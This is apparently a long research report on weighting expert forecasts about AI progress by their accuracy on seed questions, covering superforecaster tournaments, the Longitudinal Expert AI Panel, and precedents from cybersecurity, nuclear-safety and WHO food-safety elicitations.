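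Overall, the tournament's superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. Among these groups, the gap between the most and least accurate was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

The superforecasters did about as well as specialists on the specialists' own questions, which suggests that some skill carries over between fields. If all skill were tied to a field, the specialists should have clearly outperformed them. The AI results are less favorable to the superforecasters, however. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

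| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability.

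An overall score can hide a difference like this, as a simple penalty shows. For an event that happened, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and 1. On MATH, the experts' penalty is (1 − 0.214)² = 0.618 and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.093)² = 0.823. Over the four outcomes, the experts' penalties total 2.335 and the superforecasters' total 3.277, so the superforecasters are 0.942 behind.

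They have 34 other questions on which to catch up, and need to gain only 0.028 on each. For something that did not happen, the penalty is the square of the forecast. A superforecaster who gives such an event 10 percent gains 0.028 on an expert who gives it 19.5 percent, because 0.195² − 0.10² = 0.028. Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that indeed did not occur, so a habit of giving low probabilities would have had plenty of chances to pay off. (The institute reports accuracy on a standardised scale. The calculation illustrates the mechanism and does not reproduce its scores.)

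Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

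The experts thus expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made their forecasts look better on AI, which advanced quickly, and worse on green technology, which disappointed. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from general optimism about technology rather than from knowing more about AI. It is hard to say how much, especially since the four AI outcomes largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. The experts on climate technology were presumably also different people from the experts on AI.

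Seed questions can reward a tendency to expect fast progress as if it were a skill, which complicates both hypotheses. If a panel were scored only on benchmark questions in a year of rapid progress, its optimists would get the most weight, and they might then be too optimistic about how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, an improvement over five times as large as the gap between the most and least accurate groups.

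The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This suggests that weighting participants by their short-run accuracy would have barely changed the tournament's estimates of long-run risk, because accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views. It doesn't show that good short-run forecasters are bad at long-run forecasting, since nobody knows the answers for 2100.

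More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, when the institute can check whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

### Experts away from home

The tournament compared different people. A cleaner test gives the same experts questions from inside and outside their field, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock did with political forecasters. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces Tetlock's interest to the 1980s, when highly respected analysts disagreed so fundamentally about how the Cold War was going that they could hardly all have known what would happen next.

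Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own area than people who specialised in something else. Undergraduates who had read only short briefings did clearly worse than both groups. So some knowledge helped a great deal, but beyond a certain point more seemed to add little.

Most members of an AI panel are probably past that point in all three categories. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a chapter on when to trust experts, defines an expert broadly as anyone familiar enough with a subject to understand the question and answer it knowledgeably, and that definition fits them well. A chip analyst answering a question about AI prices is much more like Tetlock's visiting specialists than like the undergraduates.

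Tetlock's experts gave probabilities for events, whereas experts in the classical model give ranges. But McKenzie and colleagues studied students and IT professionals who did give ranges, and found them almost as overconfident in their own area as outside it. Overconfidence, at least, seems to carry over from one category to another.

In later work, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers put even less weight on subject knowledge. They recruited volunteers for a four-year forecasting tournament, picked out the top 2 percent as superforecasters and put them in teams, which outperformed intelligence analysts. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that Tetlock interviewed these people and concluded that mindset predicts success better than expertise does. Superforecasters allow for chance and complexity and change their minds when the facts change.

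Interviews with winners are weak evidence about causes, since many losing forecasters may also have been open-minded. The evidence also comes from geopolitical and economic questions, and AI questions may reward subject knowledge more. For example, an open-minded newcomer would still have to learn whether "GB200" means one processor or two.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences in beliefs about AI among computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If each profession had valuable private knowledge of its own category, their beliefs would probably differ at least somewhat. However, they may agree because they all read the same sources.

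### Trivia questions and software questions

If setting ranges is a general skill, people may also be able to learn it in an afternoon. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment* (Goldenson and Stoddard, 2013) describes training sessions of about three hours for 36 people, mostly graduate students with industry experience. Some answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Hoover Dam. Others answered questions about open-source software, such as how many person-years of work had gone into an office suite. They gave a 90 percent range for each answer, and after each set of questions they heard the correct answers and discussed how to do better.

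The table gives the median participant's results. Width and error are fractions of the true answer, and error is measured from the midpoint of the range.

| | General knowledge | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 29 |
| Questions | 4 sets of 20 | 3 sets of 10 |
| Ranges that contained the answer, first set | 40% | 10% |
| Ranges that contained the answer, last set | 80% | 70% |
| Width of range, first set | 0.50 | 0.31 |
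| Width of range, last set | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Error, first set | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Error, last set | 0.24 | 0.19 |

On their first attempt, people with a background in software did much worse on software questions than on trivia. Their ranges were narrower on the software questions and their estimates were worse, so predicting their software performance from their 40 percent on trivia would have greatly overestimated it. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of questions differed in difficulty and, going by the published counts, only seven people took both.

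Both training and extra information improved the software results. From the second set on, Goldenson and Stoddard gave participants more facts about each project and figures for similar systems, which would have helped even without training. The trivia participants had no such help and mainly learned to give wider ranges. Their estimates also improved, but that may be only because the last set was easier.

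A panel's first round of seed questions may measure who has stated ranges before. A superforecaster has done so hundreds of times, while a chip analyst may never have. The difference in their scores would look like a lasting difference in general skill, but a few hours of practice might remove most of it. Hanea and colleagues report that most elicitation protocols recommend practice questions, and they suggest using some from the field and some from outside it. They add that hardly anyone has rigorously tested whether this practice works. Training all panelists before scoring them still seems sensible, because any remaining differences are then more likely to reflect what they know.

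### A general habit and local knowledge

The evidence favours a general skill for setting the width of a range, and a field-specific skill for knowing where to place the range and how far it can safely be narrowed. Superforecasters kept up with specialists across many subjects, which they could not have done if all skill were field-specific. But Hemming and colleagues' experts coped less well in distant fields than they should have if all skill were general.

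A bad score therefore probably predicts performance in other categories better than a good one does. An analyst whose ranges miss six of ten answers about hardware is likely to be overconfident about prices too, where they know less. An analyst who does well on hardware may have judged uncertainty carefully, which would help with prices, or may know the chip industry very well, which would help much less.

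This judgment rests on indirect evidence, because no published study seems to have scored the same AI specialists on benchmarks, compute and prices. The AI 2025 survey comes closest, since it covered both benchmarks and revenue, but it had only one revenue question.

Such a study would need more people than most panels have. Scores on short seed sets contain a lot of luck, and luck hides whatever relationship exists between two categories. The standard formula is

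observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. Reliability is the correlation that one would see between two equally long seed sets from the same category. If it is 0.4 for both compute and price seeds, which is an assumption, then experts whose skill carried over perfectly would still show a correlation of only 0.4. If half of it carried over, so that the true correlation was 0.5, the observed one would be 0.2.

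With 20 experts, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A panel of that size could easily find "no significant relationship" between compute and price scores even if the two measured exactly the same skill. A panel would need about 47 experts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP's monthly surveys on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. LEAP is one of the few places where this might be possible, provided that enough of the same people answer questions in each category and the outcomes are known soon enough to score the forecasts.

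## When the seed mix does not fit the panel

If forecasting skill is partly specific to a field, organisers influence who looks skilled when they choose the seed questions. The mix fits the panel badly if too many questions come from one specialty, which favours its members, or if a specialty has no questions, so its members are never tested on the subject they know best.

### Three experts and twelve seeds

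An invented panel shows how far a lopsided mix can distort the weights. Its members are an evaluation insider, a hardware analyst and an economist who follows AI prices. They have equal information scores, so their weights differ only because of accuracy. Each is well calibrated in their own field but overconfident in the other two, where half of the true answers fall outside their 90 percent ranges.

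Suppose the organisers write eight benchmark seeds, two compute seeds and two price seeds. The insider's eight home questions put 0, 4, 4 and 0 answers in the four intervals, and the other four questions add one to each, for totals of 1, 5, 5 and 1. The hardware analyst has only two home questions. Five of the other ten answers fall outside the analyst's ranges, and the totals are 2, 4, 3 and 3. The same is true of the economist. The table also shows two mixes that are more even.

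| Benchmark, compute and price seeds | Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2 | Insider | 1, 5, 5, 1 | 0.92 | 93% |
| | Hardware analyst | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.036 | 3.6% |
| | Economist | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.036 | 3.6% |
| 6, 4, 2 | Insider | 1, 4, 5, 2 | 0.45 | 67% |
| | Hardware analyst | 2, 4, 4, 2 | 0.18 | 28% |
| | Economist | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.036 | 5% |
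| 4, 4, 4 | All three | 2, 4, 4, 2 | 0.18 | 33% each |

With eight benchmark seeds, the insider gets 93 percent of the weight. That is reasonable for benchmark targets. But the same weights apply to targets about chips and prices, where the panel's forecast will be nearly the same as the insider's, and the insider's ranges miss half the time. The analyst, who is well calibrated on chips, gets little weight even there. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove the analyst and the economist.

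Adding more seeds in the same proportions makes this worse. If the organisers double every number, to 16, 4 and 4 seeds, the analyst and the economist each score 0.0007 and the insider gets 99.8 percent of the weight. The larger set measures more precisely how well each expert does on a mix that is two thirds benchmark questions, but that measurement is of little use for a target question about chips.

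The balanced mix treats the three experts alike, but it also hides who knows what. The hardware analyst gets a third of the weight on a chip target, as on any other, and the organisers could have set equal weights without asking any seeds. The score of 0.18 also makes the experts look better than they are. It is above the 0.05 line, so the organisers might conclude that they have three decent all-round forecasters, although each missed half of the answers outside their own field. Twice as many balanced seeds would lower all three scores to 0.02 and reveal the overconfidence, but only scoring each category separately could show that each expert is reliable on one subject.

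Real experts' performance probably differs less between questions inside and outside their field than it does for these three. The IT professionals and students in the study by McKenzie and colleagues were badly overconfident on both. If the analyst and the economist missed only three of their ten questions outside their field, and the insider one of four, the 8, 2, 2 mix would give the analyst and the economist scores of about 0.45 each and the insider 0.68. The insider would then get 43 percent of the weight, not far above an equal share. The harm from a lopsided mix therefore depends heavily on how much worse experts are outside their field, which nobody has measured for AI specialists.

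### A specialty with no seeds

If an expert on AI policy joins the panel and the panel answers the balanced mix, all twelve questions are away questions for the new member. If half of the expert's answers again fall outside the ranges, the counts are 3, 3, 3 and 3, the score is 0.007, and the expert gets about 1 percent of the weight. The expert gets the same weight even for a target on a topic such as export controls, where they may be the only well-calibrated member.

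Twelve questions about benchmarks, chips and prices can't settle whether the expert is overconfident about policy. The organisers could easily take the 0.007 as a sign that the expert can't judge uncertainty, and they might be right, since overconfidence does seem to carry over between subjects.

The other three would not necessarily fill the gap. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. The main evidence is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years. It correctly described text predictors becoming chatbots and then agents, and its estimate of the size of the largest training run of 2024 was about right. It also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of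 which happened as described. *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo contributed to, predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

This opinion piece relies mostly on one forecaster, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general, and it doesn't show that policy experts would have done better. Still, Nardo's explanation is plausible. Extending a trend line works well for benchmark scores and training compute, but forecasters have no such line to extend when predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI.

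Organisers can write policy seeds, but it takes more effort because the classical model needs quantities and many policy questions have yes-or-no answers. They could ask how many American states will have enacted a certain kind of AI law by a given date, or how many legislators will vote for a bill that is already scheduled, rather than whether a bill will pass. These questions have clear answers within months and reward people who follow legislatures.

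### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, shows how easily a real panel could have this gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys in 2025. The last column below is a judgment about which seeds would suit each group.

| Group | Members | Share of experts | Closest seed category |
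|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 22% | Benchmark scores |
| AI industry employees | 76 | 22% | Benchmark scores, or compute and hardware |
| Economists | 68 | 20% | Prices and adoption |
| AI policy experts | 119 | 35% | None |

The largest group has no matching category. LEAP is not known to weight its members by seed scores, so this mismatch only illustrates what could go wrong if it did. The weights in its November 2025 paper correct for who responded, regardless of accuracy. They make the four groups count equally, so before other adjustments an economist's answer counts 1.75 times as much as a policy expert's.

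The group labels are also a rough guide to what people know. The policy group includes staff of Epoch AI, who would probably do very well on compute and benchmark seeds. The industry group includes employees of both Nvidia and OpenAI, who may know quite different things. LEAP assigns people by their current employer, so a computer scientist who joins a laboratory counts as industry. Organisers who want to match seeds to a panel would do better to ask members which figures they follow in their work.

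LEAP's own questions cover AI's effects on society and broad scenarios for its progress, as well as the three seed categories of inputs to AI (such as investment and electricity), capabilities, and adoption. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions an earlier survey on security and geopolitics. Any questions in that survey with early answers could serve as policy seeds.

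Benchmark questions tend to resolve first, which can make a balanced set lopsided. LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, asked about a benchmark of hard programming problems, hiring at large technology companies and data-centre capacity. The median expert expected the best score on the benchmark to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, so anyone whose range for 2026 ended below that had already missed. Nobody could score the hiring and data-centre forecasts for 2026 until the year was over. An organiser who wanted to calculate weights before then would have had only the benchmark question to use.

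The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that it was excited to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this one and "to see what they believe about other topics". This is worth studying, and LEAP's paper suggests something similar for long-run forecasts, where short-run accuracy may be the only record available. But weighting forecasters by their accuracy would be risky before checking that accuracy on benchmarks predicts accuracy on hiring.

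One member's results show how much the choice of questions can matter. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews five forecasts made for LEAP.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026, a miss |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025, a miss |
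| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025, inside the interval for that date |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high, but inside the interval so far |

Both misses were on benchmarks, and the two forecasts about AI use and revenue were holding up. Todd would therefore look overconfident on a seed set mostly about benchmarks and much better on one about adoption. Five questions are far too few to establish a pattern, and three of these were still unsettled. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey, by contrast, gave good ranges for benchmarks and poor ones for revenue. The category a forecaster does best on may depend on the year as well as the person.

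### Security experts and AI benchmarks

It can also be hard to find seed questions that fit a panel from one specialty if the target questions combine two subjects. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI increases the harm from cyberattacks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

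The nine experts considered ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers split the risk into ten factors, including the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. The experts considered each factor for AI systems at five ability levels, defined by the hardest task the AI could solve on one of two security benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates, each with a range and a confidence level. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

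Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight and did not test them on questions with known answers. Although every target mentions a benchmark, seeds about benchmarks would have been a poor test, because the experts did not have to forecast any scores. They were told what the AI could do and had to estimate what that would mean for attackers. Seeds about next month's Cybench record would have favoured an evaluation insider for knowledge that the targets did not require.

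Seeds about ransomware, such as the number of attacks a particular agency will report next quarter, would be closer to the targets. They would test knowledge of attackers but not of what AI adds. The best match might be trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with or without AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, suggest comparing the results of such trials with a risk model's estimates. An unpublished trial result would also make a good seed, since the expert has to estimate a person's success from an AI system's abilities, much as in the targets. Few such trials exist, so a panel would struggle to find ten.

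Reliable answers to seed questions are also scarce. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, report that sources differ widely on the damage from attacks, and that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. An expert could get a seed question wrong only because the organisers chose a different source from the one the expert relied on.

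Without seeds, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This check identifies people who disagree with the group but are still very confident. The researchers acknowledge that it can't show who is right, because the whole group may be far from the truth. Using it to set weights would penalise a confident expert who correctly saw something the other eight had missed.

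Adding AI specialists to the panel would broaden its knowledge, but each half of the panel would then lack expertise on part of every target question. Participants in the workshop thought that useful estimates require people who know both AI and the field at risk, and that such people are very rare. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the same shortage as a reason for trying language models as substitute experts.

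### Matching the panel or the targets

Organisers could match the seed mix to the panel, so that if a third of the members are policy experts, a third of the seeds are about policy. Everyone would then get questions from their own field, and experts may be more willing to accept weights from a test they consider fair.

But a panel's make-up depends a good deal on who agrees to take part. LEAP's initial and expanded lists included 1,640 people from industry and 881 from policy organisations. Only 57 of the industry group (3.5 percent) and 96 of the policy group (11 percent) took part. (The groups in the earlier table are larger because LEAP also admitted people whom members had recommended, and sorted everyone by current employer.) Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of those who responded. If the seed mix followed the panel, policy questions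 would get extra space partly because policy experts were more willing to answer surveys, regardless of the study's purpose.

The targets are a better guide, because weights are useful only if they are higher for people who will do well on the targets. If two thirds of the targets are about benchmarks, the 8, 2, 2 mix is defensible and the insider's high score is relevant to most of the study. If the targets are evenly divided, the seeds should be too. No published study seems to have compared the two approaches on an AI panel, so this conclusion rests on the logic of the method.

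Targets are hard to count by subject because one target can involve several. A forecast of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work, for example, depends on benchmarks, the price of running AI and perhaps the supply of chips. For a target like that, the mix should probably lean towards the subject the experts disagree about most, which in the survey by Karger and colleagues was AI's effects on the economy.

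Organisers should still check the panel's expertise against the targets. If some targets are about policy and nobody on the panel knows policy, better seeds won't help, and the organisers need to recruit someone who does. If the panel has policy experts but the organisers can't write good policy seeds, they should use equal weights for the policy targets. Hemming and colleagues recommend this for panels without relevant seeds. In the invented panel, it would raise the policy expert's weight from 1 percent to 25 percent.

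Even a seed mix that matches the targets perfectly gives poor weights for the less common categories. With the 8, 2, 2 mix, a third of the targets would be about chips and prices, and the insider would dominate those too. Organisers can check for this by recalculating the weights without the largest category. Without the eight benchmark seeds, the insider's share falls from 93 percent to about 21 percent. Four seeds are too few to trust the new figure, but such a large drop is a good reason not to use the original weights for targets about chips or prices.

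## Whether to score specialists on separate seed sets

If one set of weights can't suit targets in every category, organisers can calculate a separate set for each. On a target about chips, every expert would then get the weight they earned on compute seeds, and their answers about benchmarks and prices would not count. The case for doing this rests on three premises:

- Experts' skill differs by category.
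- Organisers can detect the difference with a realistic number of seeds.
- Every target belongs to a category.

Hanea and Nane cautiously favour separate seed sets. When an elicitation covers several sub-disciplines, they want a balanced selection of seeds from each, and they suggest that organisers with enough resources consider separate panels, each with seeds from its own sub-discipline. They offer this as practical advice and cite no test of whether separate panels forecast better. They also warn that the boundaries between sub-disciplines can be unclear.

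### What a combined score can hide

Nobody has measured how much skill differs by category among AI specialists, but evidence from other fields suggests that skill depends on both general habits and knowledge of the particular subject. Even if an expert is equally skilled in two categories, a combined score can mislead if the expert errs in different directions in each.

Suppose an expert underestimates AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimates how quickly businesses adopt it. The true answers to five benchmark seeds all fall between the expert's median and 95th percentile, and the true answers to five adoption seeds all fall between the 5th percentile and the median. If the ten seeds are pooled, the counts in the four ranges are 0, 5, 5 and 0, and the accuracy score is a respectable 0.55. If the categories are scored separately, each gets 0.046, because five out of five answers on the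 same side of the median would be unlikely by chance. Such errors are plausible, since the AI 2025 respondents guessed too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

Separate scores can also hide overconfidence. An expert who is overconfident on every topic, with half of the true answers outside their ranges, scores 0.007 on twelve seeds. If the organisers split the twelve into three sets of four, the same expert scores 0.25 on each, and no single score looks alarming. If skill is mostly general, splitting the seeds discards evidence and makes bad forecasters harder to identify.

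### How many seeds a category needs

Scoring each category separately can reveal differences between experts that do not show up on a mixed set. In the invented panel of an evaluation insider, a hardware analyst and an economist, each had a combined score of 0.18 and a third of the weight on the balanced mix of twelve seeds, four per category. The organisers can sort the same answers by category without writing new questions. In each category, the specialist's counts are 0, 2, 2 and 0, and each outsider's are 1, 1, 1 and 1.

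The table compares this with ten seeds per category, where the specialist's counts are 0, 5, 5 and 0 and each outsider's are 2, 3, 2 and 3. All three experts have the same information score. The last column assumes that each true answer has a 50 percent chance of falling above or below the outsider's range.

| Seeds per category | Seeds in total | Specialist's score | Outsider's score | Specialist's share of the weight | Chance that an outsider scores below 0.05 |
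|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 62% | 41% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.014 | 95% | 75% |

With four seeds, the specialist's share rises from 33 to 62 percent. But an outsider who misses half the time still scores 0.25, which is far too high for the organisers to conclude that anything is wrong.

The specialist's 62 percent share of the weight is also sensitive to a single miss. A well-calibrated specialist has a 34 percent chance of missing at least one of four answers. One miss, with the other three answers split between the inner intervals, lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.48 and the share to 49 percent. An outsider has a 31 percent chance of missing no more than one. With so few questions, organisers will sometimes mistake the outsider for the specialist.

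The chi-square approximation makes small sets even less reliable. Hanea and Nane simulated the statistic for well-calibrated experts and found that with ten seeds its distribution was still far from chi-square. With 100 seeds the two matched well, but no panel would answer 100. For four seeds, listing every possible outcome gives the exact probabilities. The specialist's score should then be 1 instead of 0.84, because no other result fits the stated percentiles better, and the outsider's should be 0.21 instead of 0.25. The specialist would get 71 percent of the weight. Organisers who use small sets should calculate exact scores, which takes a computer a moment, though these scores are still subject to luck.

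Recommendations on the number of seeds come from experience more than from experiments. Cooke originally advised eight to ten, whatever the number of targets. Hanea and Nane recommend at least fifteen if the study has no more than 35 targets and the experts attend a workshop of at least a day. They call this a rule of thumb and say that nobody has properly studied when experts tire. Three separately scored categories would therefore need 24 to 30 seeds under the older advice and at least 45 under the newer.

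Experts have answered long seed sets before. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, lists an older study of dikes in which 17 experts answered 47 seeds. In the 33 newer studies, he found that performance-weighted combinations were more accurate when there were more seeds, while equally weighted combinations showed no such pattern. This mildly supports using longer sets, although studies with many seeds may also have had more money and better preparation.

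AI seeds in the same category also often share a driver. If that made ten benchmark seeds only as informative as six independent ones, roughly the ratio in Calleo's panels, the outsider's score would rise from 0.014 to about 0.09, and the organisers would again be unable to rule out bad luck. They could reduce this problem by spreading the seeds over several months. A panel that meets monthly could answer ten each time, which would be less tiring than answering thirty in a day and would make it less likely that one model release decides them all.

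The same pattern of misses produces a lower accuracy score when there are more seeds, so a cut-off of 0.05 is far more lenient for a category with four seeds than for one with ten. To compare scores from sets of different sizes, Cooke keeps each expert's observed shares but uses the smaller number of seeds in the formula for both. Scores within a category don't need this adjustment if everyone answers the same questions.

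### Targets that span categories

Many of the most interesting targets span several categories. For example, the cost of a benchmark answer in 2030 depends on how capable cheap models become, what chips cost to run and how companies set prices. It isn't obvious how to use category weights to decide whose forecast should count most.

Researchers on nuclear safety faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The harm from a reactor accident depends on how a radioactive cloud spreads, how much of it settles, how much gets into food and what a given dose does to the body. American and European authorities commissioned separate elicitations on these steps. According to Cooke's list, seven experts on wet deposition (what rain washes out of the cloud) answered 19 seed questions, and four experts on the transfer of radioactive material from soil answered 31. Analysts could then feed the results into a model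 of the whole accident.

An AI panel could divide some targets in the same way. To forecast the compute of the largest training run in 2030, chip analysts could estimate the number of chips, laboratory engineers could estimate the utilisation and running time, and the organisers could multiply the distributions. But the parts are seldom independent. A laboratory that is short of chips may run them for longer, so treating chips and running time as independent would make the final range too wide. If two inputs tend to rise together, treating them as independent would make the range too narrow.

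Separate panels also did not guarantee good forecasts. On soil, the combined score (accuracy times information) was about 0.0001 whether experts were weighted by performance or equally. Dividing the question helps only if each panel includes someone who can answer its part.

Some targets are hard to divide, such as the year when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. Organisers could average the category weights according to how much of the uncertainty they think each category contributes. Say that a target is 60 percent about benchmarks and 40 percent about prices. With the weights from four seeds per category, where a specialist gets 62 percent and each outsider 19, the shares are

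insider: 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 19 = 45 percent

economist: 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 62 = 36 percent

hardware analyst: 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 19 = 19 percent.

The 60 and 40 are a matter of judgment. Organisers should write them down before they see anyone's scores, or they may be tempted to choose numbers that favour the forecasters they already trust.

### The foodborne-disease study

In a large food safety study, the seeds varied by panel. In 2013 and 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to know how much of the illness from 19 hazards, including salmonella and lead, comes from food and how much from water, soil, animals or other people. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that 72 experts served on 134 panels, each of which covered one hazard in one region or worldwide. Panels had thirteen members on average and ten to fifteen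 seeds.

Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights on 69 percent of the 112 panels that differed in membership or seeds, compared with 97 percent in 33 earlier studies. (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, give 62 percent instead of 69 for the same elicitation.) The drop from 97 to 69 percent is not evidence against tailoring seeds to panels.

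The main reason is that nobody gave a comparable group of experts one common set of seeds. The earlier studies don't provide that comparison, because each used a single panel and seeds written for that panel's own subject. In that sense, their seeds were at least as specialised as WHO's.

The two groups of studies also differed in other ways that probably mattered more. The WHO experts took part remotely, in five languages. Neither they nor the people who questioned them had done this kind of elicitation before. Only four of the 72 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, compared with more than a quarter of experts in other studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the weaker results to these practical constraints.

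WHO's seed sets were not very separate either. Hald and colleagues describe eight sets for biological hazards, with some questions in common, and one set for lead. The organisers assigned sets by hazard rather than by the expert's profession. Each set deliberately mixed topics such as food imports, child mortality and sanitation, because a panel on one hazard might include microbiologists, epidemiologists and food inspectors. An epidemiologist and a microbiologist on the same panel therefore answered the same questions, and no one learned whether either did better on those from their own discipline.

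Many of the 112 panels differed by only a few members and gave all the weight to the same people, so their results are not independent. The organisers also tested the weights on the same seeds they had used to set them, which makes performance weights look better than they are. Much of the advantage of performance weights came from narrower distributions. The average information score was 1.14 with performance weights and about 0.5 with equal weights, though equal weights tended to be slightly more accurate.

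The lead panel was the only one whose seed set shared no questions with the others. Its performance-weighted combination was also the only one with an accuracy score below 0.05, at 0.045, but with just six experts, that could easily be chance.

A US study used the opposite design for very similar targets. Beshearse, Nane and Havelaar (2021), in *Using the Classical Model for Source Attribution of Pathogen-Caused Illnesses*, describe 48 experts on 15 panels who all answered the same 14 seeds, about disease surveillance, exposure to hazards and what Americans eat. The two studies differ in many other ways, including a two-day workshop in the American one, so comparing their scores would not settle which kind of seed set is better. But they show that experienced practitioners have found both designs defensible.

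WHO's newer study falls between the two designs. *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of 41 seeds. When an expert chose a hazard and a region, software picked the thirteen matching seeds. The sanitation questions were the same for all microbes and parasites, while those on food supply varied by region. The team had also wanted surveillance questions for individual hazards, but writing them for all 34 microbes and parasites was impractical.

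An AI panel could copy this structure with, say, five seeds for everyone and eight more for each category. Someone who forecasts only chip targets would answer 13 questions, and someone who forecasts everything would answer 29. The five common seeds would also give the organisers a limited way to compare people who chose different categories.

Tailoring the seed questions did not ensure sensible answers to the target questions. Committees of specialists reviewed the weighted estimates for 29 hazards before publication. Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases*, report that the estimates for one parasite did not fit its life cycle and those for another conflicted with measured data, so they replaced both with figures from earlier research. AI forecasters rarely have facts as well established as a parasite's life cycle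 to check their answers against.

### Who decides a person's specialty

If specialists are split into separate panels, someone has to decide who belongs on each. Organisers could ask the experts to rate one another. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in subjects such as public health, frog biology and weeds. The experts rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions, then answered five to ten of them.

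People's ratings of their own expertise closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them (a correlation of 0.85), even though some participants had heard only a one-minute introduction from each of the others. But colleagues' ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop, either before or after the group discussed the questions. Higher-rated people did slightly better in most workshops. With only 13 to 25 people and so few questions in each, a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

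Other attempts to identify good forecasters by their credentials have had similar results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compares 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their employer, title and age made no clear difference, though those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, where participants forecast whether published findings would replicate, education and experience did not predict accuracy, but scores on a numeracy test were moderately predictive.

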